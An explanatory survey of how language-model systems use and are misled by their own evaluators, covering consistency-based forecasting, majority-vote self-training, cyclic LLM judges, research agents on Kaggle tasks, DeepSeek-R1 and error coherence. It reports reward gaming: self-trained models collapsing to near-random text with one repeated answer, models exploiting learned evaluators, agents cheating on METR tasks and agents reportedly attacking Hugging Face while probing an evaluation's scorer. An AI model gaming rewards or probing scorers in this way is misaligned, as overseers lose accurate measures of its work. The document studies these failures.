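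A single round of adjustment doesn't guarantee consistency. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.5 for a question, 0.6 for a paraphrase of it and 0.7 for a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program adjusts the first answer against the second and gets about 0.55. For the second question, it adjusts the answer against the third and gets about 0.65. The two adjusted answers still differ, even though they are for the same event.

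The researchers tested the program with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on news questions whose outcomes they knew but the program didn't. They graded accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% gets 0.25. The table shows the results after four rounds. The expected evidence check requires a forecast to equal the average of the forecasts for the cases where a second event does and doesn't happen, weighted by the probability of each case.

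| Check used for adjustment | Failures on that check | Average inconsistency on ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43% before, 9% after | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27% before, 3% after | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 27% before, 20% after | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Adjusting for negation removed most of the negation failures but made the forecasts less accurate and less consistent on other checks. For example, failures of the rule that limits the probability of two events both happening rose from 20% to 65%. The election example suggests a possible reason for the loss of accuracy. If the model is worse at forecasting negated questions, combining the two answers will give a less accurate forecast than its answer to the original question.

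The other two adjustments improved the Brier score by about 0.01. Part of this improvement may come from combining several estimates, whose random errors partly cancel, much as they do in AlphaZero's averages. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the program didn't reliably improve either accuracy or its consistency on checks it hadn't adjusted for.

Checking everything would also be expensive. One round of all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and four nested rounds would take 49⁴, or about 5.8 million. The researchers estimate that four rounds would cost around $2,500 per question, even with a small model.

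### Consistency as a warning sign

Models that were more consistent also tended to be more accurate. The correlation between overall inconsistency and the Brier score ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure of inconsistency. Some of this correlation arises because more capable models are better at both. Even so, a consistency test could help a developer choose between two forecasters years before anyone knows the outcomes.

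The correlation is less useful for training, because a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks perfectly. Paleka and colleagues suggest that developers could train a model on ArbitrageForecaster's adjusted answers, in the style of AlphaZero, but warn that the model might learn to score well on consistency without forecasting any better. Training only on adjusted forecasts would not reveal this problem because, unlike AlphaZero's training, it would include no true results.

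### Training on the majority answer

Other researchers have trained models to agree with themselves. The model answers a question many times, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Each answer that matches it earns a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) applied this method to the questions in a test set, without giving the model the correct answers. Unlike AlphaProof's test-time learning, which checks proofs with Lean, this method has no outside check.

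The table shows the percentage of single answers that were correct before and after training. AIME and AMC are American school mathematics contests, MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9, then 40.2 | 35.6, then 68.1 | 46.7, then 83.4 | 29.1, then 27.7 |
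| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9, then 24.0 | 32.6, then 59.3 | 55.8, then 83.2 | 33.2, then 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6, then 10.0 | 23.3, then 32.3 | 48.6, then 63.7 | 30.8, then 34.1 |

These are large gains for a method that uses no correct answers. Before training, the first model's majority answer was already correct on 37% of the AIME questions, while its single answers were correct only 12.9% of the time. Learning to give the majority answer every time would therefore raise its accuracy to about 37%, which explains much of its gain.

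Zuo and colleagues also found gains that this can't explain. On AMC, a smaller model's single answers after training were more than 20 percentage points more accurate than its majority answers before training. What a model learns on one question can help it with others, and better answers then produce better labels. Training on one test set also improved results on the others.

Some of the improvement may have come from finishing more answers within the 3,072-token limit. An answer that runs past the limit gets no credit, even if the model could have solved the problem. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the smaller model's average answer shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624.

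### Why wrong labels don't always hurt

On AIME, the majority labels were correct for only 37% of questions at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain that the model's wrong answers were scattered, so even when a label was wrong, most of the other wrong answers didn't match it and correctly earned no reward.

However, this percentage makes the training look safer than it is. Suppose the correct answer is 7, and in 100 attempts the model answers 5 17 times, 7 ten times, and other wrong numbers 73 times. The label is 5, so the 73 other wrong answers correctly earn nothing, and 73% of the rewards are right. But only the wrong answer 5 earns a reward, so training makes it more common. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gets a larger share of the vote each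 round. It proposes checking answers with an outside tool, which restores some of the information that the original method did without.

Training on the majority therefore helps when the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model answers correctly 40% of the time and its mistakes are scattered, training pushes it towards always answering correctly, but if one mistake appears 45% of the time, training pushes it towards always making that mistake. The model becomes more consistent in both cases, so a developer can't tell from its level of agreement which has happened.

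GPQA may be a harder test because its questions are multiple-choice, so wrong answers are spread over only a few options. Gains on it across six models ranged from −1.4 to 4.9 points. The models may also have lacked the necessary knowledge. When Zuo and colleagues trained the smaller model separately on each level of MATH-500, its accuracy rose by about 45 points on the easiest problems but only 17 on the hardest.

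### When agreement replaces accuracy

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran the same kind of training for longer and compared it with training on correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on contest problems outside the training sets. With two of the training sets, the majority method matched the best results of training on correct answers. With DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, it kept pace at first, but its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving.

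The model's reward jumped as its accuracy fell, because it had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. If all 32 attempts at a problem give the same answer, that answer wins the vote and every attempt earns the full reward. The strategy is perfectly consistent, but it solves only the problems whose answer happens to match. The same thing happened with one of the easier training sets when the researchers trained on it for more than two passes.

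Shafayat and colleagues found several conditions under which the model avoided or delayed the collapse:

- Small test sets: when the model trained on just the 30 AIME problems, it settled on one answer to each and stopped changing. The researchers suspect that a steady supply of new problems encourages the model to find a single answer for all of them.
- Early stopping: checking accuracy on 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, was enough to identify a good time to stop. This requires some correct answers.
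- Fixed labels: the original model voted once on every problem, and the researchers kept those labels throughout training. Giving the same answer everywhere no longer pays, because it matches few of the stored labels. Accuracy was similar to that of the ordinary method at its best, but any errors in the labels are permanent.
- Easier problems: training on the easiest third of DAPO delayed the collapse, even when the researchers identified easy problems by the size of the majority, without using correct answers.

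*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a similar approach that compares answers across different views of the data and separates the reward from the model being trained. It reports that this makes training more stable. Such methods make it harder for a model to earn rewards by giving the same answer to everything, but they offer less protection against a mistake that the model makes under every wording of a question. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the majority answer to a complex problem may reflect a systematic error.

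Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, such as the final number in a mathematics problem. Ten market analyses will rarely reach exactly the same conclusion. Developers could ask a language model to decide which analyses agree, or to pick the best one, but its judgements may also be inconsistent.

### Judges with cyclic preferences

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models give consistent judgements when they compare pairs of answers. They took three chatbots' answers to the same instructions, asked a judge model to compare each pair, and looked for cycles in its preferences. The judge saw each pair in both orders, since language models often favour an answer because of its position.

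With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when the three chatbots differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when they were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was between 20.9% and 22.9% whichever chatbots it compared. A judge choosing at random between each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance on this measure. Rewording the judge's prompt doesn't seem to help much. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier researchers tried six prompt templates with limited success.

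Most of these contradictions cancelled out over many instructions. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements, they found no cycles among 20 chatbots. But the sizes of the preferences were still inconsistent. Researchers often rank chatbots by comparing each one with a fixed baseline, and in this experiment the ranking changed with the choice of baseline.

### Turning a cycle into a ranking

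Developers often convert pairwise judgements into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item i a number β and predicts that i beats j with probability

1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

The ratings are the numbers that make the observed wins and losses most likely. They always form a consistent ranking, possibly with ties, so the method imposes coherence even on incoherent judgements.

Suppose a judge prefers report A to B, B to C, and C to A, each in 70% of comparisons. The fitted ratings then depend on which comparisons the developer runs.

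| Comparisons | Rating of A | Rating of B | Rating of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of each pair | 0 | 0 | 0 | Three-way tie |
| 100 each of A–B and B–C | 0.85 | 0 | −0.85 | A, B, C |
| 100 each of B–C and C–A | −0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | B, C, A |
| 100 each of A–B and C–A | 0 | −0.85 | 0.85 | C, A, B |
| 200 of A–B, 100 of each other pair | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0 | A, C, B |

The judge's preferences are the same in every row. With equal numbers of comparisons, the three reports tie, and the model predicts a 50% chance for every pair, although the judge clearly prefers one report in each. If the developer leaves out one pair, any of the three reports can come first, depending on which pair it is. Even with all the pairs included, comparing A with B twice as often puts A at the top.

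Real judges are usually more consistent than this, and the method can then work well. Xu and colleagues compared every chatbot with every other and fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to the results. The ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by people's votes, rose from 95.0% with a fixed baseline to 96.4%. The evidence that the new ranking was better came from those votes, which were from outside the judge.

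Full tournaments require many comparisons, so Xu and colleagues also designed one that chooses a new chatbot's opponents based on its results so far. On a leaderboard of 20, the chatbot faces 5 opponents instead of 19, and the researchers report almost the same performance. A research agent that ranks its ideas by tournament could make fewer comparisons in the same way, but its ranking would then rely on the model's predictions for the pairs it skipped.

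A developer can test those predictions by running some of the missing comparisons. In the table's second row, the ratings predict that A will beat C 84% of the time, but the judge prefers A only 30% of the time. A gap this large would reveal the cycle, but the developer would still need other information to find out which report is best.

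## Agents at work on open-ended tasks

Some agents work for hours or days on tasks where a rule can check part of the result. In a machine-learning competition, an exact formula scores every entry on hidden data, but competitors learn the final score only at the end. In software work, tests catch some faulty code. For a new scientific hypothesis, an agent may have no check except another model's opinion.

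### Searching without the test score

MLE-bench turns 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle into tasks for agents. The agent writes a program that learns from labelled examples and then makes predictions for a hidden test set. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) gave agents 24 hours for each of 22 of these tasks and counted how often the agents would have won a Kaggle medal.

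These agents search over whole programs. A move is an instruction to a language model to draft a program, fix it, improve it or combine it with another. The evaluator is five-fold cross-validation. The program trains on four-fifths of the labelled data and predicts the remaining fifth, repeats this for each fifth, and averages the results. Unlike a learned evaluator's score, this average measures real performance, although on a limited sample.

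Toledo and colleagues compared a greedy search, which always works on the program with the highest score, with an evolutionary search and MCTS. With the instructions from an earlier agent called AIDE, the other two did no better than the greedy search. As with AlphaProof, search helped little when the model's suggestions were poor. Better instructions raised the greedy search's medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%, and switching to MCTS then raised it to about 47%.

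The researchers used the test score to guide the whole search and the final choice, so they could measure how much worse the agents did without seeing it.

| Agent | Gain in medal rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Greedy search, AIDE's instructions | 16.6 |
| Greedy search, better instructions | 15.0 |
| Evolutionary search, better instructions | 12.4 |
| MCTS, better instructions | 9.4 |

The greedy searches lost the most, probably because they commit to whichever program looks best and so depend heavily on its score being right.

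The researchers then let the agents search by validation score as usual and used the test score only to choose the final program. This added 9 to 13 points, closing the whole gap for MCTS and evolutionary search and more than 60% of it for the greedy searches. So the validation score was good enough to guide MCTS to strong programs, but not to identify the strongest one at the end. In the beam-search experiments on mathematics, the evaluator often discarded every good path along the way, but these agents keep every program they write, so a low score doesn't eliminate a good one.

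A better evaluator would probably gain less than the 9 to 13 points. A test set is a limited sample, so choosing by test score is also subject to the optimizer's curse.

### Why longer searches stopped helping

Over 24 hours, AIDE's medal rate as estimated from its validation scores rose steadily, while its true medal rate levelled off and fell slightly. This looks like over-optimization. Toledo and colleagues described it as overfitting, which means fitting the particular examples used for evaluation rather than the patterns behind them.

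*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, gives a different explanation. The earlier agents measured and reported their own scores, and different programs could split the data differently. A program could therefore rank first because its validation examples happened to be easy.

Suppose one program is right on 91% of cases and another on 90%. If each is tested on its own random sample of 1,000 cases, the worse program gets the higher score about 22% of the time. If both are tested on the same 1,000 cases, and one is right where the other is wrong on only 2% of cases, the luck of the draw affects both scores almost equally, and the worse program gets the higher score only about 1% of the time.

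AIRA2 splits the data once, before the search begins. The agents train their programs on 80% of the labelled examples. A separate process scores every program on the same hidden 10%, and the last 10% is used only to choose the final program. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the system on 30 Kaggle competitions, for up to 72 hours each. The table shows its average position among human competitors, where 100 is first place and 0 is last. Each row after the first removes one feature.

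| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system with eight GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Agents never build on earlier programs | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| One GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |

With self-reported scores, the extra two days of search brought no improvement. With fixed scores, the system kept improving. (By the table, fixed scores are worth 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72, whereas the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4.)

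Choosing the final program on the untouched 10% of examples, instead of the 10% that guided the search, made hardly any difference. It should have produced much better results if the agents had been overfitting, so Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy, inconsistent scores caused the earlier stall. More search helped once the agents had a single set of scores for comparing their programs, which the earlier research agents lacked.

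The fixed scores also came from true labels, so the experiment doesn't show that consistent scores from a learned evaluator would work as well. It doesn't show which change mattered most either, because the new procedure fixed the data, hid the labels and took scoring away from the agents at the same time.

Overfitting could still appear with more search. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that when an agent tests one model after another on the same validation set, the gap between its validation score and its performance on new data can in principle be large. In the extreme case, an agent that could change one yes-or-no prediction at a time and see the score would recover 1,000 hidden labels in about 1,000 tries. Research agents are far from this extreme. On tasks that need a lot of computing, an agent with one GPU tests only about 1 to 20 programs a day, so even eight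 GPUs running for three days would test fewer than 500. The experiments that measured over-optimization selected from as many as 60,000 answers. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also warn that overfitting may become a problem as agents get more compute.

### How much the kind of search matters

AIRA2 chooses which program to work on next by rank. With N programs, it picks the one ranked r with probability proportional to

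(N − r + 1)^(1/T)

where T sets how much it explores. AIRA2 uses T = 0.2, so with ten programs it works on the best about 45% of the time, the second best 27% and the worst almost never.

Building on earlier programs in this way added about 11 points after 72 hours, compared with eight agents that started afresh each time. In the mathematics experiments, by contrast, independent attempts overtook guided search as the number of solutions grew. The two results are compatible because AIRA2's evaluator is more reliable and its search can return to any earlier program.

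A version of AIRA2 that used a newer language model scored 81.5 after 24 hours, compared with 72.7 for the best competing agent. But AIRA2 ran on eight GPUs and the competitor ran on one. After three hours, when AIRA2 had used 24 GPU-hours, the same as the competitor's total, it scored 71.7, about the same as the competitor.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results, where N is now the number of agents working in parallel and t is the time in hours:

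P = 100 · g/(g + 1), where g = 0.973 · log(2.631t + 1) · log(4.854N + 1)

With base-10 logarithms, the formula predicts a position of about 78 for eight agents after 72 hours, close to the measured 76.0, and about 80 after 144 hours. It describes the diminishing returns well. But the researchers chose a formula in which performance approaches 100 as time increases, so it can't be evidence that more search will always help.

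*FML-bench* (2026) compared six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks and found that a greedy search nearly matched the best tree search. Greedy search tended to do better on tasks where many changes brought an improvement, while tree or evolutionary search tended to do better where few did. Another agent, which explored more widely only when it stopped improving, beat all six. The amount of compute an agent used wasn't significantly associated with its final performance.

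### Faults in the tests

A score that comes from running a program can still be wrong. Hambardzumyan and colleagues saw mistakes in evaluation code that produced a perfect validation score whatever the data. Once a search has a program with a perfect score, no correctly scored program can outrank it, and later work builds on the faulty one. This can happen even if the search produces the mistake by accident, because it keeps whatever scores highest.

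Tests can also reject good work. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of coding agents, runs tests on agents' repairs to real software. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them. The audit focused on problems that models often failed, so the rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower.

If a test wrongly accepts bad repairs, more attempts make the agent more likely to submit one. If a test wrongly rejects a good repair, more attempts may eventually produce one that passes, but it may be no better than those the agent discarded. When Lean rejects a correct argument because a step is missing, the author can add the step, but no amount of work on a correct repair will make it pass a test that requires the wrong behaviour.

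### When a model is the only judge

On many websites, an agent has no fixed rule for judging whether it is close to finishing a task. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) describes an early attempt to use search without such a rule. A language model serves as the evaluator. It receives the task, screenshots of the pages visited so far, the agent's previous actions and the current web address, and estimates the likelihood that the agent has reached the goal. The system averages 20 such estimates for each page and always continues the search from the page with the highest average.

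Averaging the 20 estimates reduces their random error by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 20, but doesn't reduce the errors they share. For example, if a confirmation page looks the same whether the agent ordered the right printer or the wrong one, all 20 estimates may be high even when the order is wrong.

The search looked up to five actions ahead, with five options at each point. A complete tree would have 3,905 positions below the start, but each search had a budget of 20 positions, so the evaluator had to rule out nearly all of them unexamined. The researchers could measure the results because they used 1,722 benchmark tasks, but the agent had only its model's estimate.

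Wei and colleagues suggest choosing how a search combines its scores based on how reliable its evaluator is. If an exact check such as unit tests decides success, the search can give each position the highest score found below it, because a single success is enough. Averaging, as AlphaZero does, is safer when the scores are noisy, so it suits a web agent that relies on a model's judgement.

Google's AI co-scientist proposes scientific hypotheses, which may take years of laboratory work to test. It compares the hypotheses in a tournament, rewrites them and gives each an Elo rating, the rating system used in chess. A hypothesis rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of their comparisons.

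*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) states that these ratings come from the system's own evaluation and not from ground truth. To check them, the researchers had the system answer graduate-level science questions from GPQA, grouped the answers by rating, and compared each group's rating with its share of correct answers. They report that the two agreed.

This is useful evidence that the ratings aren't arbitrary. But GPQA questions have known answers, while a new hypothesis may be original, testable and wrong. Agreement across groups of answers also doesn't show that the rating is reliable for the highest-rated hypothesis, which is the one a scientist would most likely pursue.

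In another experiment, human experts supplied their best guesses, and the system refined them. The ratings of the refined guesses rose with more compute and eventually passed those of hypotheses the system had produced alone. The refined ideas may well have been better, but ratings would also rise if the system learned to write hypotheses in a style that its own judge rated highly. Only results from outside the tournament could distinguish between the two explanations.

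### Training on a learned score for a short time

Developers face the same choice of evaluator when they train the models inside agents. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason at length before answering. In mathematics and programming, the company scored the model by fixed rules, comparing final answers with known solutions or running code on tests. It chose not to use learned evaluators of either whole answers or single steps for these tasks, because it had seen models learn to exploit them during large-scale training.

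In this training, the model writes 16 answers to each question, and each answer i receives the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of all 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of all 16 rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If one answer is correct and earns 1 while the other 15 earn 0, the correct one has an advantage of 3.87. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal, so the question has no effect on training.

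Suppose a learned evaluator instead gives one bad answer 0.51 and fifteen other bad answers 0.50. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges this difference and gives the first answer an advantage of 3.87, the same as if it had been the only correct one. When small differences between scores are mostly error, training will reinforce that error as strongly as it would a real difference in quality.

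With rule-based rewards alone, an early version of the model improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME contest. For writing and general conversation, where no rule was available, DeepSeek used learned evaluators. It trained one on 66,000 pairs of answers that another of its models had compared. But it used rewards from these evaluators only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training on them led the model to exploit them.

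This last stage of training raised the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of answers to general requests, from 62.1 to 87.6, while its AIME score rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. A language model grades the AlpacaEval answers, so part of the gain on that test may reflect what such models tend to score highly. DeepSeek concludes that its method should work for any task with a reliable verifier, and that tasks without one remain an open problem.

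DeepSeek-R1 tries alternatives and goes back over its steps within one long piece of reasoning, without a separate program to search a tree of answers. It writes more for harder problems. AIRA2, a later system, lets a reasoning model work this way on each program but keeps an outer search that compares the finished programs by measured score.

### Whether longer reasoning makes errors less consistent

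Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked what kinds of mistakes models make when they reason or act for a long time. They ran each model many times on the same task and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if all of its error comes from variance.

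Suppose two coding agents each pass half of ten tests on average. The first passes the same five tests every time and always fails the others, so its error-incoherence is 0%. The second passes each test in half of its attempts. Its total error per test is 0.5, with 0.25 from bias and 0.25 from variance, so its error-incoherence is 50%.

This sense of coherence is narrower than having choices that fit one stable ranking. An agent with a fixed goal and unreliable predictions could fail in a different way each time and get a high incoherence score, while an agent that always stopped after the first step would score 0.

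Error-incoherence can also rise as a model improves. For a single test that a model passes with probability p, the total error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence, the variance divided by the total error, is p. A model that goes from never passing the test to passing it 90% of the time goes from 0 to 90% incoherent. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a model can have lower error and higher error-incoherence, since the measure describes the mistakes that remain.

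The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included GPQA, general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI system would behave in risky situations. On every task, error-incoherence was higher when the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this pattern. The researchers therefore also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, split at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate but had clearly higher error-incoherence.

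Larger models didn't reliably fix the problem. On general-knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, although this second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

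### Why chess gives the opposite result

More search made Leela's evaluations much more consistent, whereas language models' errors were less consistent when the models reasoned for longer. The results differ for several reasons.

One difference is that Fluri and colleagues set how long Leela searched, whereas in the main comparisons of Hägele and colleagues the models determined their own reasoning length. A model may write more because it has already gone wrong and keeps changing its approach. When Hägele and colleagues set larger reasoning budgets themselves, which is closer to the chess experiment, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

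The two systems also use extra computation differently. Leela averages the scores of many positions, whereas a chain of reasoning follows a single path, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. Hägele and colleagues tested averaging by combining up to 32 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and the bias stayed the same. If bias² and variance both start at 0.2, combining 32 answers reduces error-incoherence from 50% to about 3%.

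This suggests that an outer search could make an inconsistent model much more consistent, as it does in chess. The remaining error would be bias, which averaging can't reduce. High error-incoherence even helps if an exact check is available. A model that passes a test half the time has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, while a model that always makes the same mistake will never pass.

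Agents can't always use this remedy because they often can't undo an action and try again. Hägele and colleagues expect errors to accumulate in such tasks unless something corrects them along the way.

The researchers predict from these results that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This prediction relies on tasks with known right answers. They needed those answers to measure bias, so they avoided tasks that only a language model could judge. When answers were open-ended, they could measure only how much the answers varied.

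They also note that a model's bias can come partly from a training objective that differs from what its developers intended. They believe this part was small in their experiments, but worry that it would come to dominate where the objective is poorly specified, as models improve and their other errors shrink. An agent that searches for whatever a learned evaluator rewards has this problem. Better search and better models would make it more consistent, but a growing share of its errors would come from the evaluator.

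### What counts as success, and what causes it

Long tasks also make measurements harder to interpret. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

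An example shows why the treatment of cheating can have such a large effect. Suppose that on tasks of a certain length a model succeeds honestly in 40% of attempts, cheats in 30% and fails in 30%. Its success rate is 40% if evaluators count cheating as failure, 57% if they discard the attempts that involved cheating, and 70% if they count cheating as success. Only the first figure is below one half, so tasks of that length fall outside the model's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

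Researchers sometimes try to infer an agent's goal from records of what it did. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This finding describes a pattern in the agents' actions and written reasoning, but it doesn't establish why they studied the scorer. Earlier training may have rewarded them for studying scorers, something in their instructions may have prompted it, or they may have worked out for themselves that it would help.

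To tell these apart, researchers would have to change one thing at a time, for example by running the same agents with a scorer they already understood, or by training similar agents without the suspect rewards. The AIRA2 experiments are more informative about cause because Hambardzumyan and colleagues removed only the fixed scores, so they could attribute the change in results to how the system scored its programs. Nobody has published a comparable test for most working agents, which differ in their models, instructions, tools, search and evaluators all at once.
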